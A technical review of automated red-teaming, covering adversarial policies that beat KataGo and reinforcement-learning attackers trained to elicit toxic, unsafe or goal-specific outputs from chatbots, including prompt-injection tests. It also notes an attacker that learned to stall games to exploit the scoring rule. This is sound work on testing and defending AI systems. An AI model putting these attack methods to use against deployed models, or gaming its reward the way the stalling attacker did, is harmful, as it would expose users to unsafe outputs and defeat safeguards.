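Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions examined after *c*, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the attacker's policy gives to *c*, and *S* counts the positions examined from a given point on, excluding unfinished ones in which the target is to move. The second term, weighted by the constant α, favors plausible-looking moves that the search has rarely tried. When KataGo is to move, the search samples a reply from KataGo's own policy. The attacker can therefore run the target's network on any position, but it has no access to the parameters. The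 sampled replies come from KataGo without search, so the attacker underestimates the strength of a KataGo that searches. A more accurate variant also simulates the target's search, but the computation this requires grows with the target's visits.

The attacker thus gets more than one bit of information per game. It queries the target and also learns to predict things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. Those predictions can improve even when it loses. The margin of defeat could also matter slightly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that used the same attack method, valued a loss at −1.35 if the opponent controlled the whole board and at −1 if the score was zero.

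### Winning on a scoring rule

The earliest successful attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is a V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The attacker passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo gets no points for the area containing the stray stones.

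Some Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality, because human players would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the game. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the scoring rules they used, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off the option that lets it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo had also misread the position. After its last move, it predicted a win by 135 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* explained that KataGo had not learned to recognize, without search, every position in which passing is dangerous. A little search is enough to avoid this mistake, and the attack stopped working at 32 visits.

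The reply establishes that KataGo made a mistake under the rules it was given. Those rules guarantee that an input is valid, but they don't determine whether the resulting failure matters to people who use KataGo to play or study Go.

The researchers then made the objection largely irrelevant. They barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. A new attacker trained against the patched version learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones instead. It also beat the unpatched version, so its success did not depend on the patch or on the scoring of stray stones.

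### Starting from a random network

The new attacker began with random parameters. Wang and colleagues had ruled out copying KataGo's, and they expected a random start to encourage exploration. But a random network loses practically every game against a strong program, so they used a target curriculum of 28 stages. The first opponent was an early version of KataGo that had completed less than 0.5% of the final version's training steps. Its network was the same size as the attacker's, and it did not search. Once the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. The eleventh version was the final one, and its search was then increased in stages from 2 visits to 131,072. The attacker had to win 75% of its games to pass each of these later stages.

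The steps between targets must be small enough for the attacker to keep learning. Tseng and colleagues moved one attacker up to a target with 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. It made better progress when they restarted the sequence at 4 visits. Winning 3% of games evidently gave the attacker too few wins to learn from, even with the additional feedback.

Like the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, the attacker learns from weaker versions of its target, but it depends less on weak and strong versions failing in the same ways. The tricks that beat the earliest versions of KataGo did not work on later ones, so the attacker kept replacing them. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups that were nearly out of space, which beat the final KataGo only when KataGo played without search. From about 270 million steps, it mostly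 used the attack it became known for. It began to win consistently against KataGo at 4,096 visits only towards the end of its 545 million steps.

Wang and colleagues also tested four simple strategies against the patched final version of KataGo: random legal moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, and copying the opponent's moves in mirror image. None worked well, though mirroring won very occasionally. The passing attacker started against a much easier opponent, an unpatched version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Without search, that version lost every game to a player that made random legal moves and passed when passing would win.

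This suggests that an attacker can succeed without pre-training if a rule guarantees valid inputs and some targets are easy enough for an untrained attacker to beat. Go meets both conditions, partly because KataGo's developers publish versions from throughout its training, including weak early ones. The three-digit adder meets the first, since a short program can ensure that every question is valid. For requests to a language model, no such rule separates what a user might plausibly write from nonsense, so the attacker has to learn the difference another way, such as through pre-training.

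Skill at the target's task may even hinder an attacker. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had clearly improved, though it might have risen later. A network that already plays Go well probably rarely tries the bad-looking moves these attacks depend on.

### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than a club player

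The finished attacker used 600 visits per move in these games against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it takes too long to be practical. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

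Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training took more compute, which lowers the share to about 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for about half as long, won 94% of its games against the patched target at 4,096 visits. The attacker played about 1 million training games, fewer than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but its games took more compute because the target searched so much in the later stages of training.

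The attacker plays at a beginner's level against people. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu on a public Go server after more than 2,300 games. It is at a disadvantage against humans because it plans as if they were KataGo, but its success against KataGo still clearly doesn't come from general skill.

A human can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against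 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. The attack exploits a weakness that many programs share, but the trained attacker's play was tuned to KataGo. A person could adapt the idea to a new opponent.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

A group of connected stones survives as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the group with a move that any casual player would find. But for most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

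David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information about liberties from stone to stone without detecting when that information has gone all the way around the ring. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the ring as very safe. Wu reported in an online discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that in many positions the error disappears when the ring is broken and the other relevant features are left unchanged. Tseng and colleagues found the same effect in a Go program of their own. In a position that Black was winning, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of victory, and changing a single stone to break the ring cut this to 1.7%. These edits show that the ring causes the misjudgment, but not that repeated counting is the mechanism.

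Tens of millions of self-play games had not corrected the error, because such rings are rare in normal play. Both players run the same network, so they misjudge a ring in the same way when one does appear, and neither tries to create one. More self-play doesn't necessarily help. Tseng and colleagues tracked two programs through training and found that they became more vulnerable to the attack as they became stronger.

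### Three defenses, each beaten by a new attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions taken from the attack, later raising this to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original attacker was losing every test game against KataGo when it used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions of December 2023 and May 2024 and tested two further defenses. One alternated for nine rounds between training the target against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved target. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

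| Defended target | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

All four attackers used rings. Their compute figures include the training of the earlier attackers they started from. The transformer's figure is so high because the target had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the existing attacker to it took 409. Starting from an earlier attacker can save a lot of training. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 additional GPU-days.

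The nine-round defense offered some protection. Two attackers that had not taken part in the rounds won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Those low win rates are weak evidence that the target is safe at high search, because the attacker that took part in all nine rounds still won 59% at 4,096 visits. An attacker's progress is also hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with search, so a flat training curve may mean only that the tester stopped too early.

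In one attack on the December 2023 version, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then prevents it from recapturing. This attack doesn't use rings. The attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but far fewer at high search. During training, it also learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the scoring program would judge the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. The researchers first counted such games as losses, then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped.

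Each defense worked well against the attacks it had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the target to resist them. The compute needed to find new attacks therefore limited how many the target could learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but a single trained attacker adds little variety. One of theirs built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. A participant in *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, an online discussion of the follow-up, expects any one attacker to find one or two flaws more or less by chance, then settle on them and miss the many others.

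A search that needs less compute might find more failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations that defeat a trained agent and doesn't train an attacker. It uses quality-diversity search, a family of methods that collect many different solutions instead of refining one. The work contrasts this with the compute-intensive training and tree search behind the KataGo attack. But Wang and colleagues point out that searching for situations in Go is an easier problem, because the target might never let an opponent reach them. They built a position by hand that Black can win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played itself from that position, it lost as Black 40% of the time, but the position looks quite unlike any from a real game. An attacker that starts from an empty board must also bring about the positions it exploits, so each of its wins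 shows that the failure can happen in an actual game.

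## Language models that write test questions for other language models

Conversation has no rules that guarantee valid inputs, as Go does, so an attacker that writes chat messages usually starts from a pre-trained language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used one to write questions for a chatbot, and a classifier checked the replies for offensive language. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.) Testers had mostly relied on people to write such questions, which is expensive and misses some failures. In a summary of the work, Perez and colleagues give the example of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter bot. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but in 2016 users found one it had missed and provoked Tay into racist and sexual posts, and Microsoft withdrew the bot within 16 hours.

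### Four ways to produce a question

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was the same model with a different prompt. The judge was a much smaller Gopher model, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability *r* that a reply was offensive, and a reply counted as a failure if *r* was at least 0.5. Any text with a question mark counted as valid. This check is weak, but a model trained on human writing mostly produces sensible questions anyway.

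The researchers produced questions in four stages:

1. **Zero-shot generation.** The attacker continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It has had no training for the task and learns nothing from the target.
2. **Few-shot generation.** The prompt also contains five of the zero-shot questions as examples. The chance of picking a question is proportional to $e^{10r}$, so one that drew a clearly offensive reply is up to 22,000 times as likely to appear as one that drew a harmless reply.
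3. **Supervised training.** The attacker trains for one pass on the zero-shot questions that made the target fail.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised attacker, training rewards questions that draw offensive replies, with a KL penalty of weight α.

| Source of the questions | Failing replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
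| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how closely each question's wording matches that of the most similar question among 1,000 others from the same source, so a higher score means less variety.

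Zero-shot generation is random probing from a fixed distribution, which consists of the questions the pre-trained model tends to write for someone. The target failed on 3.7% of them. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 questions on average to see a first failure, and a GRPO group of 64 would contain both successes and failures 91% of the time. These failures were not rare. Half a million zero-shot questions produced 18,444 of them, more than a tester could practically read, before reinforcement learning raised the number of failures per question by a factor of 11.

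Perez and colleagues looked for other kinds of failure by changing the attacker's prompt, and therefore its starting distribution, without training it. When they prompted it for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some of the numbers were real. The same procedure for home addresses produced only one reply with an address, which appeared to be made up. They concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of revealing real addresses. That conclusion is fair for the kind of question this prompt produces, but an attacker with a different starting distribution might have found more.

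### A reward that registers near misses

The reward for a valid question was

$$-\log(1-r),$$

and a text without a question mark earned −3. The reward is about 0.01 when the judge puts the probability of offence at 1%, 0.11 at 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. The signal was therefore a classifier's graded score, which is much denser than pass or fail. Even if all 64 questions in a group drew acceptable replies, the attacker could still learn which reply the judge found most doubtful.

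The penalty for a missing question mark gives the attacker another kind of information. Unlike the adder's attacker, this one earns different rewards for an invalid text and for a valid question that the target handles well. The experiment therefore showed that a language model can learn to attack another one, but under easier conditions than when failures are rare and the feedback is only pass or fail.

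### Many wordings of one question

With α at 0.4, the trained attacker succeeded slightly more often than the paid workers, and its questions were about as varied. Lowering α to 0.35 doubled its success rate but nearly halved the share of unique three-word sequences. At 0.3, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these asked the chatbot in some form what it would do if nobody could see it. Weakening the KL penalty made the attacker more successful but less varied, and no setting the researchers tried gave both a high success rate and varied questions.

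Few-shot generation did better in one respect, because it could produce more failures with little loss of variety. As the researchers made the choice of examples for a 7-billion-parameter attacker favour past successes more strongly, failing replies rose from 4.3% to 13.4%. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions overlap in wording, rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. However, the attacker relied increasingly on provocation, and the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%.

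Attacks also become less varied when the reward is strictly pass or fail. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker on such a reward. After every second attacker update, Tava also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. Early in training, about 4% of attempts succeeded and 39% of groups were useful, so there was no cold start. After 24 updates, the average distance between attacks on the same subject had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level in all three runs, while success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety first rose well above its starting level, so a tester who stopped early might have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

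In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava found that attacks narrowed more against a target that never changed. Their variety fell to 50% of its starting level after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the target kept learning. This suggests that the target's growing resistance did not cause the narrowing by closing off one kind of attack after another. From the first update on, successful attacks resembled each other more than attacks in general did, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Learning from success therefore keeps pushing the attacker toward what already works. Halving the learning rate made little difference. Each condition was run only once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

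### Paying the attacker for novelty

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual objective does not reward the attacker for trying anything new. If the starting model is a poor attacker, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve variety also prevents the attacker from improving.

Their method keeps a record of every question the attacker has written during training. Each new question *x* draws a reply *y* from the target, and a classifier gives the reply a toxicity score *R*(*y*). The program then compares *x* with the whole record in two ways: by overlap in wording, and by the similarity of their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Training maximises the average of

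$$R(y)-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{wording}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x),$$

minus the KL penalty. Both *B* terms are negative similarities, so a question earns less each time the attacker repeats it. The term with $\log\pi(x)$ is an entropy bonus, which favours questions the attacker was unlikely to write and so keeps its choices random. The λ coefficients set the weight of each term.

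In a first test, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review to make the target continue it offensively. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained without the novelty terms, and its inputs were much more varied. When the targets were instruction-following models, it found more failures and more varied ones, probably because finding any failure in those models required more exploration. The entropy bonus alone helped little, and neither changing the KL weight nor sampling more randomly from an ordinary attacker matched the full method.

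In the best-known result, an attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat to give replies the judge rated toxic. Meta had trained Llama 2 7B Chat to avoid toxic replies, and it had produced none on a standard set of test prompts. But the count of 196 depends heavily on the judge, which gave a toxicity of 94% to one published reply that only explains why a language model can't become a doctor.

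The reward depends on the record of past questions, but that record is not part of the attacker's input, so a finished attacker cannot check which questions it has already written. Hong and colleagues measured variety across all the questions written during training, which is the right measure for someone who wants to collect failures during that period. It is weaker evidence of how varied the finished attacker's questions are.

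### Separate goals and successive attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) relied less on the attacker for variety. They first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. One harmless goal is to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, and the test checks whether the reply does so. Such goals are easy to generate because they only have to be varied, and the attacker is trained to turn them into successful attacks.

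For each goal, the attacker receives an example request and writes an attack. A language model then applies the test to the target's reply, and the probability it gives to "yes" serves as a graded reward. Next, the attacker tries the same goal again. This time its prompt includes its earlier attempts and their results, and it earns more the further the new attempt is from the most similar earlier one. To measure this distance, the researchers remove from each embedding the directions that distinguish one goal from another, so that what remains mostly reflects style and tactics. The total reward is a product:

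$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{style}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The second factor keeps the first attempt at each goal close to its example, and the third applies only to later attempts. The fourth discourages long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks seem novel by adding arbitrary text. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them greatly reduces the product. If they were added, the attacker could make up for low variety with more success.

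The researchers trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table covers attempts to draw out unsafe content. Variety is the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, so identical attacks would score 0.

| Attacker | Success | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
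| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, successive attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Success with the novelty reward varied so much between training runs that its average is not very informative. The spread, a standard deviation or similar measure, was 42 percentage points. The other comparisons show more clearly that separate goals and successive attempts restored much of the variety lost with plain reinforcement learning, but modestly reduced success.

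However, the attacker largely ignored the goals, because half of the success reward came from a general filter for unsafe content, which was easier to satisfy than the test for the specific goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved their assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on successive ones. They also tested *prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output that the target reads. In that experiment, success depended only on the test for the specific goal, and the attacker rewarded for style achieved its goals 35% of the time, compared with 2% without training.

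### Sampling successes instead of maximising success

An attacker can earn the maximum reward by repeating one question. To discourage this, *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker as a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), which learns to write each question with a probability proportional to its reward. If one question has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, rather than writing only that question.

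The reward combines toxicity with plausibility:

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\;a(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The expectation is over the target's replies, *a*(*x*) is the probability of the question under the starting model, and β and γ control how sharply the two parts distinguish between questions. Training reduces the loss

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^{2},$$

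where *Z* is a constant that the program learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every question exactly when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. If the attacker writes a successful question too often, this loss pushes the probability of that question down. REINFORCE would push it up again after every success.

With γ = 1, the ideal distribution has the same form as the best attacker under a KL penalty, which Dymetman derived. Any advantage would therefore come from how training reaches that distribution. The loss applies to any question, even one the current attacker didn't write, so the program can store a rare success and train on it many times. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a later variant, keeps the proportional target but changes the loss.

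This stage worked well against models without safety training. Against Google's Gemma 2B, which had such training, only 12% of the attacker's prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspect the reward was too sparse, since few prompts drew a toxic reply. They also found it hard to choose β and γ so that the attacker's prompts both succeeded and varied.

Their second stage discards the trained attacker but keeps every prompt from the first stage that scored above one threshold for toxicity and another for plausibility. It then trains the original model to imitate these prompts, giving each equal weight. This is close to the supervised stage of Perez and colleagues, but the examples come from a trained search instead of random probing. In one experiment, the second stage took two hours, after nearly 42 hours for the first.

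The two-stage attacker succeeded 85% of the time against Gemma 2B. Plain reinforcement learning reached 98%, but its prompts were almost identical to one another. The attacker trained with the novelty reward found no failures. It also failed against Llama 2 7B Chat, although Hong and colleagues had counted 196 toxic replies from that model. The two groups used different judges, which may explain much of the difference in results.

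The researchers sent the prompts written for Gemma 2B to ten other models. The two-stage attacker's more varied prompts worked on all ten, succeeding between 23% and 77% of the time. Prompts from plain reinforcement learning succeeded 91% of the time on one model and never on the other nine. The varied prompts were also more useful for training the target to resist attacks. After Gemma 2B was trained to refuse them, the two-stage attacker's success rate fell to about 4%, while training on any other method's prompts left it above 80%. However, this test used the same attacker that supplied the training prompts, and the Go experiments showed that a new attacker can change such a result considerably.

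### A benchmark and a general-purpose attacker

By 2025, researchers had proposed many such rewards, often with small differences in implementation that made them hard to compare. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five methods for training attackers with reinforcement learning on a common codebase. The five included plain reinforcement learning and the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues, but not the methods of Beutel or Lee and their colleagues. No attacker scored above 0.5 on a measure that multiplies each prompt's toxicity by its variety and excludes gibberish. Attackers trained with fluency as a constraint, with a weight that adjusted during training, did better than the one trained with fluency added to the reward at a fixed weight.

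When Zheng and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the attacker's training, the score hardly changed. It dropped sharply only when they also removed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They conclude that attackers need both, but their results support a weaker claim. The attacker seems to need some limit on how much training changes it, but the experiment does not establish that this limit has to be the KL penalty. The benchmark is also small. GPT-2, a model from 2019, served as both attacker and target, and the attacker could write only ten tokens.

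*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, April 2026) presents an attacker that accepts any goal described in ordinary language, including goals absent from its training. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Like Beutel and colleagues, they put much of the variety into the attacker's instructions. For each goal, a larger model wrote up to 100 specific cases and 20 general ways to disguise a request, and they combined these into more than 36,000 training prompts.

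The reward was close to pass or fail: 1 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed, and −0.2 for output the program could not extract an attack from. A language model judged success using a checklist that another model had written for the goal. Sparse feedback caused little trouble because the untrained attacker already succeeded 34% of the time on the goals used in training. If every prompt had this success rate, 87% of the groups of five attempts would have been useful for training because they included both a success and a failure.

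Training raised success on those goals from 34% to 85%. On new goals, where separate rule-based detectors judged success, it rose only from 21% to 29%, though an attacker trained against a different target reached 38%. The change of judge may explain part of the gap between old and new goals. For some new goals, success peaked after one pass through the training prompts and then fell, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to the goals it was trained on.

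On average, successful attacks from the best trained models were slightly less varied than those from the untrained model. Among the trained models, though, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for distance from a set of attacks written by the untrained model. In one configuration, this increased both variety and success on new goals, with a small loss on familiar ones. When they added it to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often the extra reward would help.

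Deciding what counts as variety is part of the difficulty. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks from an attacker trained with the novelty reward scored fairly well on distance but looked much alike to a human reader. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the same problem in attacks on AI agents. An attacker can satisfy a variety reward by rewording a few strategies, and its coverage of strategies outside its training stops growing. The paper proposes keeping an updated record of the strategies that have worked and rewarding the attacker for finding others.

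*CoFiBreak* (2026) points to another flaw in embedding distance, which is that it depends on what the attacker asks for as well as how it asks. It replaces this distance with a reward based on a list of strategies, from broad types to fine-grained ones. On several leading models, the resulting attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the strongest alternative. The model that classifies the strategies cost about $24 per training run. But the list is fixed before training, so the reward cannot recognise strategies that are not on it.

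## Two ways to get a signal from a rare behaviour: a proxy reward and weakened targets

Most of the attackers that wrote test questions for chatbots learned from a graded score. Such a score doesn't help when the target gives every attempt the same refusal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that to steer a search toward an event that has not happened yet, a score must rank some unsuccessful attempts above others. Researchers have found two ways to create such differences, and both use a second model that shows the behaviour more readily than the target. One turns that model's responses into a *proxy reward*, a graded score that replaces the rare failure signal in training. The other trains the attacker on weakened versions of the target before it attacks the real one.

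### From a behaviour back to a prompt

Both methods build on *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker, called an investigator, takes a behaviour as input and learns a distribution over prompts that produce it, so one trained attacker can find prompts for many behaviours. In the simplest version, the behaviour is an exact text *y*, and the attacker has to find a prompt *x* that makes the target write it.

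The reward is $\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target responds to *x* with *y*. A program can calculate this by feeding *x* and *y* to the target and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in *y*, so the target never has to generate *y*. If a new prompt raises the probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the reward goes up by 6.9, although no practical number of samples would reveal the difference.

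The researchers generated plausible prompts with a reverse model, a language model trained to predict a prompt from the target's response. They made the training data by running the target on many existing prompts and recording its responses, which is easier than finding a prompt for a given response. After training on a million of these pairs from web pages, the reverse model wrote prompts on the right topic, but they often failed to produce the exact text.

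Direct preference optimization then makes the attacker more reliable. The attacker writes several prompts for the same text, the program compares them in pairs by reward, and training makes the higher-reward prompt in each pair more probable relative to the other. This raised the average reward but reduced variety. In some runs, the attacker learned to do little except ask the target to repeat the text.

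To find other approaches, Li and colleagues repeated the preference training with a changed reward,

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log \pi_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{earlier}}$ averages the attackers from the previous rounds. A prompt that those attackers would probably have written now loses reward, so a round that follows one full of repetition has to try something else. The final attacker is a mixture of all the rounds. On web text, preference training had cut the entropy of the prompts, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 0.90 to 0.40. A mixture of four rounds raised it to 1.43, and its best prompts also earned more than those from a single round.

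Most behaviours that matter to a tester are not exact texts. For these, the researchers wrote a rubric, a description that a judge model can check. They first trained one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric, then trained the attacker to find prompts for those responses. Training the attacker directly on the judge's score worked much worse.

On 50 requests that Llama 3.1 8B is supposed to refuse, the reverse model alone succeeded 42% of the time and preference training raised this to 98%, counting the best of 25 prompts for each request. The reverse model was trained on logs of real conversations, which may include human-written attacks. When the researchers replaced the logs with synthetic conversations, the attacker still succeeded on all 50 requests, but its prompts no longer worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 26% had succeeded before. In a separate test of getting the target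 to endorse common misconceptions, the reverse model alone succeeded 82% of the time and the full method 85%. Those failures were common enough that sampling from a good starting distribution found most of them.

### A lower bound on a rare failure

The two-part method has to choose a response before it has a prompt, so it may choose one that the target would never give. In 2025, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab that also took part in the investigator work, introduced the *propensity bound*, a reward that avoids this problem. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's research, Schwettmann (2025) explains that the rewards for very rare behaviours were too sparse, so the team drew responses from a separate model to get a smoother reward.

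Call the separate model the helper. For a given prompt *x*, let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the target gives response *y*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the helper does. Suppose for now that every response the helper gives counts as a failure. The target's failure rate *f*(*x*) is the sum of *p*(*y*|*x*) over all failing responses, so it is at least as large as the sum over those the helper can give. That smaller sum equals the average of *p*/*q* over responses drawn from the helper. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

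$$\log f(x)\;\ge\;\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the bound. The ratio *p*/*q* is the kind of weight used in importance sampling, applied here to responses instead of starting conditions. Averaging the ratio would estimate the failure rate without bias, but for long texts nearly every sampled ratio is practically zero and a few large ones dominate the average. The logarithm of the ratio stays in a manageable range, so the attacker can learn something from even a single response.

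The table compares three prompts in a small example where the target has only two failing responses, A and B, and a helper gives each half the time. It shows the bound converted from a logarithm back to a probability.

| Prompt | Target gives A | Target gives B | True failure rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

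For prompt 1, the helper's response A gets a reward of ln(0.0008/0.5) = −6.44 and B gets ln(0.0002/0.5) = −7.82. The average is −7.13, which is the logarithm of 0.0008. Prompt 2 is twice as likely to cause a failure, and its average reward is 0.69 higher. A tester using the proxy reward needs about ten responses to each prompt to tell the two apart with confidence, compared with roughly 10,000 for a tester who only counts failures.

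Prompt 3 causes failures no more often than prompt 1 but earns a higher reward, because the target now divides its failures between A and B in the same proportions as the helper. The bound equals the true failure rate only when these proportions match. An attacker can therefore raise its reward by making the target resemble the helper more closely, without making failure more likely. A high value of the bound still guarantees a high failure rate, but an increase in the bound doesn't guarantee an increase in failures.

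A real helper doesn't fail every time, and a judge may give partial credit. If *S* is the judge's score, running from −100 for a useless response to 0 for a complete failure of the target, the reward becomes

$$\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x),\qquad y\sim q,$$

where λ sets the weight of the judge. The same inequality shows that the average reward can't exceed the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda S}$ over the target's own responses. With λ around 1, that average is almost exactly the probability of a full score, unless full scores are extremely rare, because a response that falls 17 points short contributes less than a ten-millionth as much.

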